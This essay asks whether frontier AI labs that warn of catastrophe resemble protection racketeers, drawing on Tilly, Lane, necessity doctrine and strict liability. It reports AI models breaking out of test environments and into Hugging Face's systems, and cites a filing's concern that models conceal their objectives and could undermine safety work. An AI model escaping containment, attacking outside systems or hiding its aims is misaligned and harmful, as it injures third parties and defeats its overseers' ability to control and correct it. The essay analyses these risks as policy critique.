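# Frontier AI Labs That Build Dangerous AI and Claim Authority to Contain It

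## What the labs build, what they warn of and what they decide

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models; the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Such a model is a computer program that gets its abilities from training, in which software adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text and performs tasks well. Programmers do not write its behaviour line by line and cannot simply read it off from the numbers. Training takes enormous computing power, which few companies can afford. The labs sell access to their models as chatbots, coding tools and agents (systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision), and use the same models to help build the next ones.

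Some leaders of frontier AI labs say that what they build could cause a catastrophe. Their companies also design the safeguards against it and, for the most part, decide whether those safeguards are good enough. Supporters say the labs are taking responsibility for a technology that others would build less carefully. Critics compare the arrangement to a protection racket, in which whoever charges for protection also produces the danger. Nearly everyone in this dispute has an interest in the outcome, since the labs have products and shares to sell, and the officials who respond to them have powers to gain or an industry to promote.

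### The dangers the labs name

The labs repeatedly warn of loss of control, cyberattacks and biological weapons. Loss of control means that an AI system pursues something its makers did not intend and they can no longer stop or correct it. The usual fear with cyberattacks and biological weapons is misuse, in which someone who intends harm gets the necessary skill from a model. The difference affects who is to blame, because a lab that loses control of its own system has no criminal or foreign state to share the blame with.

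The fullest warnings come from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he described cyberattacks as a present danger, citing Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as evidence that such models could disrupt banks, critical infrastructure and national security. He expected biological risks to follow soon and thought that serious risks from AI acting on its own might not be far behind. He added that severe biological risks could be much harder to manage than cyber risks, because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders in biology. He compared current models to aircraft and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if badly designed. He wrote that later models might be closer to nuclear materials that someone could turn into a weapon.

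By September, Amodei had put loss of control first on his list and concluded that the labs must slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. He feared that this process could outrun anyone's ability to understand and control the results. The second was an event that summer.

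In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models had carried it out.

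Amodei acknowledged that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, but he worried about a stronger system with the same faults. He wrote that within six to twelve months, a swarm of such agents might be able to take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is a forecast by the head of OpenAI's chief rival, though he wrote that similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic too. The break-in happened during a test, without any customer misusing a product, so OpenAI's choice of how to test had consequences for people outside the company.

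Before a company sells shares to the American public, it must by law file a prospectus that lists the risks to investors. Anthropic repeated its warnings in its prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed on October 26, about three weeks before it set the price of its shares (Anthropic, 2026). According to Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Anthropic told investors of concerns that advanced AI, without enough safeguards and oversight, could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An existential risk is one that threatens human survival or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic acknowledged that people "within our organization" share the concern. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and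 25%.

The prospectus also describes how Anthropic might lose control of its models. They write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. A model with the wrong aims could therefore undermine the safety work or plant weaknesses in the training of its successors. The models have also become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, and Anthropic's ability to measure how well their aims match its intentions "may decline as a result". Anthropic doubted that the insurance industry as a whole could cover the loss if the worst happened.

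Such passages are weak evidence, because lawyers write risk sections partly to protect a company from later lawsuits and have every reason to include too much. Their length is weak evidence too. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's filing and only 15,600 in that of Meta, Facebook's parent, but 50,400 in that of Quantinuum, another technology company. Anthropic's list stands out for its content, since by Mills's account no company in modern history had gone to such existential extremes in a share offering.

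Readers disagree about whether the warning exaggerates or understates the danger. The British politician Darren Jones, quoted in City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*, described a debate that ran from fears for "the end of humanity" to claims of "marketing hype" by companies about to sell shares. The suspicion of hype has some basis, because a product powerful enough to be dangerous also sounds valuable. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has long warned of extinction from AI, found that Anthropic mentioned the existential danger only briefly, tried to sound like a normal company and played the risk down "quite a lot". His reading fits the filing better, because Anthropic reported a concern without attaching a probability to it, while its chief executive has publicly given one that would alarm most investors. Jones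 concluded that governments must step in "either way", and the labs are now the ones making decisions about the danger, whether they exaggerate or understate it.

### What the labs decide for other people

A lab first decides how capable its next model should be, how soon to build it and how much of the work to hand over to AI. Amodei wrote in September that companies must pursue recursive self-improvement "very carefully, if at all", but the companies still decide whether to pursue it. He committed Anthropic to accepting outside evaluators with access like that of employees, and made the further steps of his plan depend on coordination across the industry and then among governments. Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic will not slow down on its own. There is an argument for not doing so, since a lab that slows down alone may only hand the lead to someone else. But the pace at which the danger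 grows then depends on what a few competitors expect of one another.

The lab then judges when a model is safe enough. It chooses the tests and the pass mark, and in most cases it also runs the tests and interprets the results. Anthropic does this under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules that ties stronger safeguards to more dangerous abilities. Drawing on experience, Amodei defended the voluntary form by arguing that with a rigid list, requirements that matter very little are likely to take up 95% of the effort, while some of the largest risks turn out not to be on the list; a company can revise its own framework far more easily than a legislature can revise a law. This is sensible engineering, but it also means that the company can loosen the rules that bind it. Much therefore depends on the people in charge. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of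 accelerating ambition*, relates a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

Labs also decide who can use their models and for what purposes. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, did not receive Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to a Financial Times report cited by City AM. A British government spokesperson replied that the institute was still working closely with Anthropic. Anthropic, an American company, also refused to let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by designating the company a national security risk, as Nolan recounts. Many people who distrust the labs would applaud that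 refusal, but it was still a private company's decision about what an elected government may do, and a different company could have decided otherwise.

Finally, the lab chooses what to disclose. After the Hugging Face incident, other AI executives pressed OpenAI for details. OpenAI promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers and its own safety committee but gave no date, and its president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions (Fortune, 2026). Delay can be responsible, because an early account may be wrong and details may help attackers. But outsiders could not judge whether this delay was responsible, because OpenAI was withholding the facts they needed. In Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation and added that AI safety "won't be solved by any single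 company working in secret". Delangue has an interest in that view because his business depends on sharing AI models openly, though he was also speaking for the company that was breached.

Every manufacturer makes some choices for other people. A car maker's decisions about brakes, for example, affect pedestrians. But a public regulator must certify a new airliner before it enters service, and its passengers have chosen to fly. A failure of the kind the labs describe would harm people who never used their products and may never have heard of them. Governments have begun to limit the labs' discretion, but only lightly so far. In September 2026, six companies signed a one-page White House accord whose terms Basu summed up as "police yourselves".

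### Competence, justification and the right to decide

A lab that makes these decisions may be claiming that it is competent to contain the danger, that it is justified in trying, or that it has the right to decide for everyone else. Each claim needs a different kind of support, but speakers on both sides of the debate switch between them.

The evidence that the labs can contain dangerous AI competently is mixed. The labs have the models, the computing power and many of the people who understand them, and Amodei is right that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions. But Anthropic admitted to investors that its models' capabilities might "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safeguards. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety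 decisions", which suggests that he did not think it could do so yet.

Whether a lab is justified in building dangerous AI depends on what would happen if it did not. Amodei argued that refusing to build AI would deprive humanity of its benefits, which he thinks include cures for most major diseases, or would leave the technology to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic therefore sought a middle way. It would show that a careful company can succeed commercially and so make rivals compete on safety, an effect Amodei calls a race to the top. If he is right about what would happen without such a company, that is a serious reason to build. Whether a company has such a reason is a separate question from whether it has the necessary skill.

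Of all their claims, labs state the right to decide least often. Amodei comes close to rejecting it. In June he wrote that AI would soon be too capable to be "fully entrusted to either governments or companies", and in September that "society must have a say". He has also asked for laws that would let the government block dangerous models. The strongest version of the labs' position is that somebody has to make these decisions until public institutions are ready, and that the people who understand the technology are asking to hand some of them over. A critic can reply that the labs keep training stronger models in the meantime, so the public will take over a situation it never chose.

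An example helps to separate power, justification, authority and legitimacy. One boiler heats every home in a block of flats, and one resident, a heating engineer, holds the only key to the boiler room. She has power over her neighbours because she can turn off their heat whether they agree or not. One night she smells gas and shuts the boiler down. She has a justification, a good reason for what she did, and a passing stranger who smelled the gas would have had the same one. That reason does not entitle her to set everyone's temperature next winter and send them the bill. For that she would need authority, which is a right to decide for others and not just the ability to do so. If she claimed authority and the neighbours obeyed because they wanted to be warm, her claim would be effective but not rightful. It would lack legitimacy, the standing that makes a claim to authority rightful. She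 might gain legitimacy if the residents elected her, could inspect her work and could replace her. Her skill is a good reason to elect her, but skill alone does not make her claim legitimate.

The labs' power is not in dispute. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying in January that AI companies control large datacenters, train the leading models, know best how to use them and in some cases reach tens or hundreds of millions of people every day. He called the companies "the next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments, an admission against his own interest. A good purpose does not turn this power into authority. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh the interests of people affected by its conduct alongside those of its shareholders, and its charter commits it to the long-term benefit of humanity. That commitment places a duty on Anthropic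 but does not amount to permission from humanity.

The neighbours would see their engineer differently if she had installed the boiler herself, without asking them, and if it were an experimental type that nobody else in the building knew how to repair. She would have as good a reason as before to shut it down when she smelled gas, and they would need her skill more than ever, but they would need it because of what she had done. The sociologist Charles Tilly defined a racketeer as someone who produces both a danger and, at a price, the shield against it. In his terms, the question is whether the frontier labs shield the public from a danger that would exist without them or charge it for protection from one that they produce.

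## What makes protection a racket

Tilly's definition comes from *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985), which argued that European rulers built their states much as gangsters build a territory, by beating their rivals and making the people inside it pay for the fighting. Tilly offered this as an analogy, said he was not branding all generals and statesmen as murderers or thieves, and admitted that the argument came with "no evidence worthy of the name". The essay therefore cannot prove that any government is criminal, let alone an AI company, but its definitions are exact enough to test a company against.

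### Racketeers and legitimate protectors

Protection can mean a sturdy roof, an insurance policy, or the service of a local strongman who makes merchants pay to avoid damage that he himself threatens to do. For Tilly, which meaning applies depends mainly on whether the threat is real and comes from outside. A racketeer produces the danger that he charges people to avoid. A legitimate protector supplies a shield that people need but "has little control over the danger's appearance", and he has a stronger claim to legitimacy if he charges no more than his competitors. The best offer comes from someone who reliably keeps off both local racketeers and outside marauders at a low price.

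Tilly widened the test when he turned to governments. A government runs a protection racket to the extent that the threats it guards against "are imaginary or are consequences of its own activities", so being a racket is a matter of degree. The test covers two different wrongs, inventing a threat and creating a real one. Tilly also allowed that a neighbourhood mobster may really be, as he claims, a brothel's best guarantee against police interference. A lab's safeguards could likewise work well and still be part of a racket.

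### What a protector earns, and for whom

Tilly took his arithmetic from Frederic Lane, an economic historian of Venice who held that governments sell protection whether people want it or not. Suppose a prince can hold off foreign enemies and keep his own subjects in line for 50 million pounds, and he extracts 75 million in taxes for the purpose. He keeps the remaining 25 million as tribute, a monopoly profit he can take because his subjects have no other protector. One of his merchants pays 10 pounds of those taxes and gets secure access to world markets, while foreign competitors pay their own princes 15 pounds each. Lane called the merchant's 5-pound gain protection rent, the advantage of having a more efficient protector than one's rivals.

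For a lab, the 50 would be what it spends on testing, safeguards and monitoring to keep its models from doing harm. The 75 would be the part of its income that customers pay for that protection, and the tribute would be the difference. Nobody can work out these figures from a lab's accounts, because one subscription pays for both the coding help and the safeguards. The labs may not be making a profit yet. Matt Stoller, who writes about monopolies, thought they were probably losing money in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (2026). But their owners have gained from the rising value of their shares. *The Superintelligence Racket*, an essay by Alberto Toscano published in In These Times on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, puts the value of Google's $33 billion investment in the company at more than $140 billion. Most of that gain is not tribute in Lane's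 sense, because investors were paying for everything they expect AI to sell.

Protection rent is easier to find. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview as too dangerous for general release but let selected companies use it to repair their own software. ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, pointed out that Google could secure its browser while its competitors had to wait.

Lane's sum measures how much a protector keeps, regardless of who the enemies are or where they came from. Tilly noted that demobilised soldiers often turned bandit. Suppose, going beyond Lane, that the prince spends 30 of his 50 megapounds hunting bandits whom his own wars produced. His tribute is still 25. But without those wars his subjects would have needed only 20 megapounds' worth of protection, and they pay 75, so he costs them 55. Similarly, a lab could keep honest books and make no profit on safety,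 yet still leave others paying to guard against a danger it had produced. How much they pay because of the lab depends on the baseline, meaning what would have happened without it.

Lane also expected protectors to behave differently depending on who owned them. If citizens in general owned the government, its managers would keep down both the cost of protection and the tribute. A self-interested monarch would seek the largest tribute. Managers who owned the government would also charge a high price, and would let costs rise by paying themselves well. Tilly added a fourth owner, a dominant class, which would take the profit and arrange the protection rents to suit its own businesses.

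Anthropic resembles this last case in one respect. According to In These Times, Amazon, Google and Microsoft are its investors, customers, competitors and suppliers of computing power. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reported that Google and Microsoft were also among the companies that got Mythos early. That fits Tilly's prediction, although their software runs on so many computers that a lab with purely public aims might also have picked them. The proposal in Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) is closer to ownership by citizens. It would turn the labs into national laboratories under democratic control if they fail in the financial markets. Tilly called effective ownership by citizens a "distant ideal", and a government that owned a lab could still run it as a monarch would.

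A prince who takes tribute also needs other powerful people to tolerate it. Tilly borrowed an "agreeably cynical" definition of legitimacy from the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, which is the probability that other authorities will act to confirm an authority's decisions. The people who must obey are "not usually as important as other power-holders". Tilly added that others are more likely to confirm the decisions of an authority that controls substantial force, because they fear retaliation and want stability. Labs have no armies, but officials who count on AI investment for economic growth have a comparable reason to go along with them. The White House accord that left six companies to police themselves confirmed their decisions in Stinchcombe's sense. The Pentagon refused to confirm a lab's decision when it designated Anthropic a national security risk. This kind of legitimacy helps predict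 whether a claim to decide will succeed, but it doesn't make the claim rightful, since a gangster backed by the police and judges would have it too.

### The four racket tests

This gives four tests of a racket: the protector creates the danger, charges for protection against it, controls whether it appears, and leaves people no way out. The first two come from Tilly's definition of a racketeer, and the third from his contrast with a legitimate protector, who has little control over the danger. The fourth comes from his disagreement with Lane, who called taxpayers "customers" because they could always refuse to pay and take the consequences. Tilly thought this brushed aside the objection that the sale is forced, as it is when a shopkeeper must pay or have a brick thrown through the window.

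Of the tests for a racket, the labs come closest to meeting the one that requires the protector to make the danger. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) recounts that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their own models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. *What if Anthropic Might Have Found a Better Business Model* contrasts such labs with security companies like CrowdStrike, which also earn more when the world is more frightening but do not cause the attacks they sell defences against. It argues that a lab selling protection against its own models' abilities would be the threat's "proximate cause". The argument is strongest when a lab loses control of its model. A criminal who misuses a model is using a skill the lab supplied for a purpose of their own, so a closer look at causes is needed to tell whether the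 lab created the danger, hastened it or only revealed it.

The comparison with a racket is weaker when it comes to charging for protection. Most customers pay for help with code, documents and research, and would keep paying if nobody had ever mentioned extinction. According to Platformer, Anthropic gave $100 million in usage credits to the companies that were using Mythos to repair software. Free use may create paying customers later, but it doesn't look like extortion. Toscano argued that for these companies, predicting disaster and making money are now "one and the same enterprise", but his figures show how much money depends on AI, not how much people pay to be safe from it. The labs could also gain power rather than money, if frightened governments let them write rules in their own favor, but a critic who claims this has to point to the rules.

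The labs and their critics mean different things by control. *Making Sense of AI Dread?* (Paul Barrett, 2026) answered Amodei's September call for a slowdown by telling him to "just do it" at his own company. The labs reply that one company's restraint would not remove the danger, and their rivals' progress partly supports this. Schneier on Security puts open-source and Chinese competitors only a few months behind, giving away the kind of model that the leading labs sell. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported that about 1,300 employees of Western AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI, which suggests that they did not expect any single employer to manage it. So a lab can speed up or delay a new ability by some months, but it can rarely decide whether the ability arrives at all. It has more control over its own accidents, since no competitor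 made OpenAI run its tests in a way that let the models reach Hugging Face.

Customers of AI labs can leave easily. In *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, Cory Doctorow (2026), a writer and long-standing critic of technology monopolies, describes asking makers of AI gadgets at a trade fair what they would do if their chatbot supplier raised its prices. All of them said they had designed their products to switch suppliers with a click. But switching suppliers does nothing about an escaped model or a cyberattack, and someone who has never used a chatbot has no supplier to leave. A mobster charges the same people he traps, whereas the people who cannot escape the labs' risks mostly pay the labs nothing.

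A more important mismatch is that the strongman's threat depends on whether people pay. He breaks the windows of those who refuse and spares the rest. No lab has threatened to release a dangerous model on people who cancel their subscriptions. A model that escaped control could harm paying customers, non-customers and the lab's own staff. Since paying the lab exempts nobody from that harm, there is no extortion.

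A frontier lab is therefore more like a factory that pollutes a river and has begun to sell water filters than like a gangster. The factory creates the danger and some people downstream will pay for a filter, but it earns most of its money from other goods. Closing it would not clean the river if other factories kept polluting upstream. It threatens no one, but the people who drink the water still cannot escape the danger. This comparison is less insulting than Tilly's, but the factory is still responsible for its pollution, and nobody would think that making filters entitled it to decide how dirty the river may be.

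### Whether a racket needs intent

Unlike an ordinary racketeer, who knows what he is doing, the rulers Tilly describes did not intend to create national states and generally did not foresee them. They fought to check their competitors and enjoy power within their territory. Under Tilly's wider test, therefore, a threat counts if it results from a government's activities, whatever the government's purposes.

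The labs' case looks similar. Platformer reported that the dangers of Anthropic's Mythos model came from the same general improvements that every lab pursues, not from special training in hacking. Anthropic did not create these dangers in order to sell protection from them. But once a lab has seen general improvements produce one such model, it can foresee the next, and people are usually responsible for harm they foresee as well as harm they intend.

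When an action serves both safety and profit, it reveals little about a company's motives, since a sincere company and a cynical one could both restrict the same model. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* says that Anthropic's actions are quite understandable as business and that only its justifications set it apart, because they fuel cynicism and give the company "its magic".

If intent does not matter, though, the idea of a racket may apply too broadly. A carmaker that sells airbags creates a danger and charges for protection from it. Few people would call it a racketeer, because buyers can do without its cars and public rules limit the danger to everyone else. The four tests limit the idea without requiring anyone to know an executive's intent. Calling a person a racketeer, however, accuses him of extortion, which requires intent. Proof that Amodei means every word he writes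 would answer that accusation, but it would not change who makes the danger or who cannot escape it.

### An invented danger or a real one

Under Tilly's wider test, protection is a racket if the threat is imaginary or the protector created it. Critics make both charges against the labs, often without distinguishing between them.

Stoller made the first charge, writing that executives had "engineered a slow-motion panic" and that the companies behind it were trying to decide how the public would govern them. Doctorow supplied a motive, arguing that customers can switch so easily that each lab must keep spending vast sums to stay ahead, and that the labs could escape only by agreeing to stop competing. Antitrust law forbids such a pact, and Chinese companies would catch up in the meantime. Fear of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, might persuade governments to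 permit the pact and keep the Chinese companies out. Doctorow calls this kind of alarm "criti-hype", in which critics repeat the industry's boasts and add only that what they describe is bad.

Nicolas Kayser-Bril's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (2026) compares the labs with the tobacco companies, which from 1953 responded to evidence of harm by calling for more research. He wrote it for AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives draw attention away from present harms, such as discrimination and deepfakes, by talking about future ones. In March 2023 several of them called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it. The European Union was negotiating its AI Act at the time. That September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated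 the warning of extinction and praised the industry's voluntary rules, and a few months later she pushed to weaken the law. Kayser-Bril doubts that there was a secret plan and thinks the executives probably saw that the story worked and kept telling it.

The labs answer that the fear predates their products. In 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" (Platformer, *Sam Altman's second thoughts*). In July 2025, Amodei vehemently denied a charge by Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, that he was seeking power, according to Fortune (2025). In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) objected to earlier alarmist warnings that borrowed the language of religion or science fiction, and asked for a sober discussion of a danger he thought was considerably closer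 than it had been in 2023.

A warning that a company has made for years can still serve its interests. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) describes how, within days of filing confidentially to sell shares, Anthropic suggested a slowdown, provided that its global peers agreed and somebody could enforce it. A company risks little by making such an offer when it does not expect the conditions to be met. But self-interest alone does not make a warning false, and the Hugging Face break-in is hard to explain as marketing, because the victim reported it before OpenAI had said anything. Stoller himself conceded that the technology was improving and that "some dangerous events have happened recently". There is therefore good evidence that AI agents can break into other companies' computers. The evidence for extinction is mainly the judgment of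 people who build the models, so the charge that the danger is invented is more plausible there.

Jacob Coxon made the opposite charge on September 8, 2026, when he announced his resignation after three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic. In posts that reached more than 100 million people overnight, he wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he considered their safety work inadequate to the pressure it operates under, but did not call it fake. He also denied that the fear was a marketing stunt. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that executives soften their language in public and express more fear in private. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he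 had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. This is good evidence that he is sincere, but it doesn't show that his forecast for the end of the decade is right, and a researcher who has spent three years among people with the same fear may have picked it up from them.

Neither company replied to Coxon at once, but two senior researchers at Anthropic did, and they agreed with him about the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads its work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best", but said it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Anthropic had recently promised to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", and four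 days after the resignation Amodei published his call for a slowdown. In their defence, then, the labs accept that the danger is real and that they are building towards it, but argue that others would build the same thing with less care (the replacement argument).

A critic cannot consistently call superintelligence a fable and also accuse the labs of gambling with people's lives by racing towards it. The two charges are compatible only if they concern different dangers, as they do in the computer scientist Cal Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Newport does not believe that agents built on language models can become superintelligent by themselves. He is alarmed by a narrow class of agents that have hacking tools and few or no safety checks, and that run for days without supervision. He thinks the labs could stop building them today with almost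 no loss of revenue. The need to find out what a model can do before criminals do may justify removing safeguards in tests, but it does not excuse running those tests where the agents can get out.

The charges also lead to opposite policies. In Doctorow's account, the labs want relief from competition, and a joint slowdown would give it to them. Coxon blames the competition, because he thinks the labs care more about beating each other than about safety. Using antitrust law to block a joint slowdown would break up a cartel if Doctorow is right, but would force the labs to keep racing if Coxon is right.

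## Creating a danger, hastening it, revealing it and responding to it

Whether the labs should slow down together or compete harder depends partly on what each contributes to the danger. Tilly asked only whether a protector produces the danger. That question is too coarse for a company that trains AI models, because the company can create a danger, hasten it, add to it, reveal it or respond to it, and can do several of these with a single model.

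### Five relations to a danger

Suppose a volunteer firefighter sets fire to a barn and then drives the engine that puts it out. He created the danger, because the barn would not have burned without him. He also responded to it, perhaps bravely. The family in the farmhouse next door is safer than if he had set the fire and left, but less safe than if he had never set it.

A skier crosses a snow-loaded slope on Tuesday and sets off an avalanche that would have happened by Sunday anyway. It buries a village whose people had planned to leave on Thursday. By hastening the avalanche, the skier took away the time the villagers needed to escape.

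An old dam above a town is failing, so an engineer builds a second one upstream to hold back the water during repairs. The town is safer if her dam holds, but if it breaks, a larger flood hits the old dam, which was already weak. She hopes to reduce a danger she did not create, but she has added a second dam that can fail.

A locksmith discovers that a bent hairpin opens a popular lock, and she publishes the trick. She has revealed an existing danger, which some burglars may already have known about, and owners can now change their locks. But she has also taught the trick to more people, so she may have hastened some burglaries. She would hasten fewer if she told the manufacturer a few weeks before publishing.

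A doctor who travels abroad to treat patients in an epidemic is only responding to a danger, which is the position every protector would like to be in.

A frontier lab can be in any of these positions. OpenAI created the danger to Hugging Face, because its models carried out the attack. A lab hastens a danger when it gives criminals an ability that a competitor's model would have given them later. It adds to a danger when it trains another model that thieves could steal, even if several such models already exist. It responds to a danger when it helps a hospital defend itself against somebody else's model. A lab's tests may also reveal what a model can do, but unlike the locksmith, who did not make the lock, the lab gave the model that ability by training it.

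### What would have happened anyway

A lab's effect on a danger is the difference between the world with the lab and the baseline without it. Suppose the skier's avalanche kills all 100 people in the village on Tuesday, and five of them would have refused to leave and died on Sunday anyway. Measured against the baseline, the skier caused 95 additional deaths. Yet he set off the slide that killed all 100, and the families of those five could fairly blame him if he had skied past a warning sign. A hired killer is likewise a murderer even when the measured harm is zero because a second killer would otherwise have killed the same victim.

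The same holds for a lab whose model helps criminals break into hospitals six months before a rival's model would have done so. The measured harm is six months of break-ins, plus whatever the hospitals would have gained from the extra time, which depends on whether they would have repaired their systems or waited for the first attack. Either way, the criminals used this lab's model. The lab can therefore reasonably answer "it was coming anyway" when asked how much worse it made things, but not when asked who helped the criminals.

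Nobody can observe a baseline, and whoever chooses it can often determine the conclusion. The firefighter who started the fire would prefer a comparison that begins just after he lit it, because that leaves out the harm he caused. Anthropic could compare the present world with one in which it never existed, one in which it trained only models weaker than its competitors', or one in which its founders spent their careers lobbying for stricter laws. If its rivals are reckless, it will look most useful in the first comparison and less useful in the others.

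The baseline may also depend on the lab's own past. Rivals may be only six months behind because the lab showed that a method worked, trained engineers they later hired, or proved to investors that the product would sell. The lab could then truthfully say that someone else would soon have built the same model, but its own earlier work would be part of the reason.

### When the rescuer made the emergency

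Public Citizen, an American consumer group, accused the AI companies of fighting regulation and then wanting to "cry for help when the dangers they helped create come knocking". Criminal lawyers have long argued over a similar problem. Someone who burns a farmer's field to stop a forest fire from reaching a town may have a defence to arson, called necessity or the choice of evils, but it is harder to decide whether the defence should apply if that person also started the forest fire.

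The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 for states to adopt, covers this case in section 3.02(2). A person who recklessly or negligently caused the emergency loses the defence against any charge for which that degree of fault is enough to convict. Recklessness means consciously taking an unjustified risk, and negligence means missing a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. A court could therefore convict a careless camper of negligently burning the field, but not of burning it intentionally. Hawaii's *Choice of evils* statute contains almost the same rule. But Hoffheimer found in *Codifying Necessity* that the federal government and most states have refused to enact any form of the defence.

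In *Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense*, Robinson (1985) found two faults in the Code's rule. If a spark from a camper van's defective muffler starts the forest fire, the rule doesn't make clear whether the driver must have been negligent about the muffler, the spark, the fire or the threat to the town. The rule also doesn't mention people who create an emergency on purpose. Read literally, it would deny a defence to the careless driver but allow it to a man who sets the forest alight as a pretext for burning his enemy's farm.

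Robinson proposed judging the two acts separately. The man would keep his defence for burning the field, and the state would punish him for starting the forest fire, according to what he intended or foresaw when he started it. Robinson argued that once the forest is burning, everyone should want the firebreak, no matter who makes it. If the law denied the man a defence, he would have less reason to save the town, and a farmer who cared more about his crop than about the townspeople could lawfully stop him. Alexander (2021), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Defense*, agreed that this raises no deep puzzle, since a person who was culpable at one moment can be blameless at a later one.

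Christopher (2017), in *Exculpation as Inculpation*, reports that most theorists side with Robinson but most courts do not, and traces the courts' approach to the principle that people with "unclean hands" forfeit the defence. DeGirolami (2009), in *Culpability in Creating the Choice of Evils*, defended the courts with a case adapted from one he had argued as a prosecutor. A drunk man may have stabbed his partner with a broken bottle. She is bleeding heavily, so he drives her to hospital while still drunk. DeGirolami thought a court should presume against the defence if the man's own crime had caused the emergency, because wrongdoers deserve punishment, not praise. The man could overcome the presumption by showing, for instance, that the harm he prevented clearly and substantially outweighed the harm he did.

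These rules concern crimes, and training a powerful model is generally not a crime, so they apply to labs only by analogy. On Robinson's view, a lab that has built a dangerous model is right to restrict it, warn the people at risk and help them repair their systems. Having created the danger should not make it hesitate. But these steps would not excuse the decision to build the model. DeGirolami would be less willing to call the lab's response justified, and he too would hold the lab responsible for the emergency. Robinson's approach suits AI better, because the people at risk need the lab's help however the danger arose.

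His question about the muffler also has a counterpart here, because a critic who calls a lab reckless has to say whether the reckless act was founding the company, training the model, removing its safeguards for a test or running the test where the model could reach the internet. The labs would struggle to claim that they had not noticed the risk, because they have been warning of it for years. They have to argue that it was worth taking, and they usually defend the decision to build with the replacement argument. That argument does not justify a badly isolated test. A lab also cannot describe every new model as a firebreak, because a stronger model built to defend against existing ones may protect people from them but could also create a new danger.

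### Paying for whatever escapes

Another branch of law, strict liability, holds people responsible for harm even if they were not at fault. In *Rylands v Fletcher*, which the House of Lords decided in 1868, water from a mill owner's new reservoir had flooded a neighbour's coal mine. According to The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026), the rule from that case is that anyone who keeps a thing "likely to do mischief if it escapes" must pay for the natural consequences of its escape, however careful they were.

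Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability* sets out the modern American test from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute. An activity is abnormally dangerous if it is not in common use and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. In one hypothetical case, a farmer burns off straw with every sensible precaution, but about one such fire in ten escapes anyway. An earlier version of the test also weighed the activity's value, but Simmons (2009) points out that the newer one dropped this factor. A lab therefore could not defend itself by arguing that AI may cure diseases.

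After the Hugging Face attack, Porcaro (2026) argued in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that frontier models fit this description. Their makers say that the models are getting better at breaking into computers and that no safeguard is perfect, which amounts to admitting that care cannot remove the risk. Porcaro conceded that courts have traditionally applied the rule to injuries and damaged property, not to stolen data. Another obstacle is that the activity must be uncommon, and many people use AI. The Conversation suggests that lawyers could get around this requirement by suing over experimental systems that most people cannot obtain. Shavell (2024) would remove the requirement because it exempts dangerous activities merely for being common.

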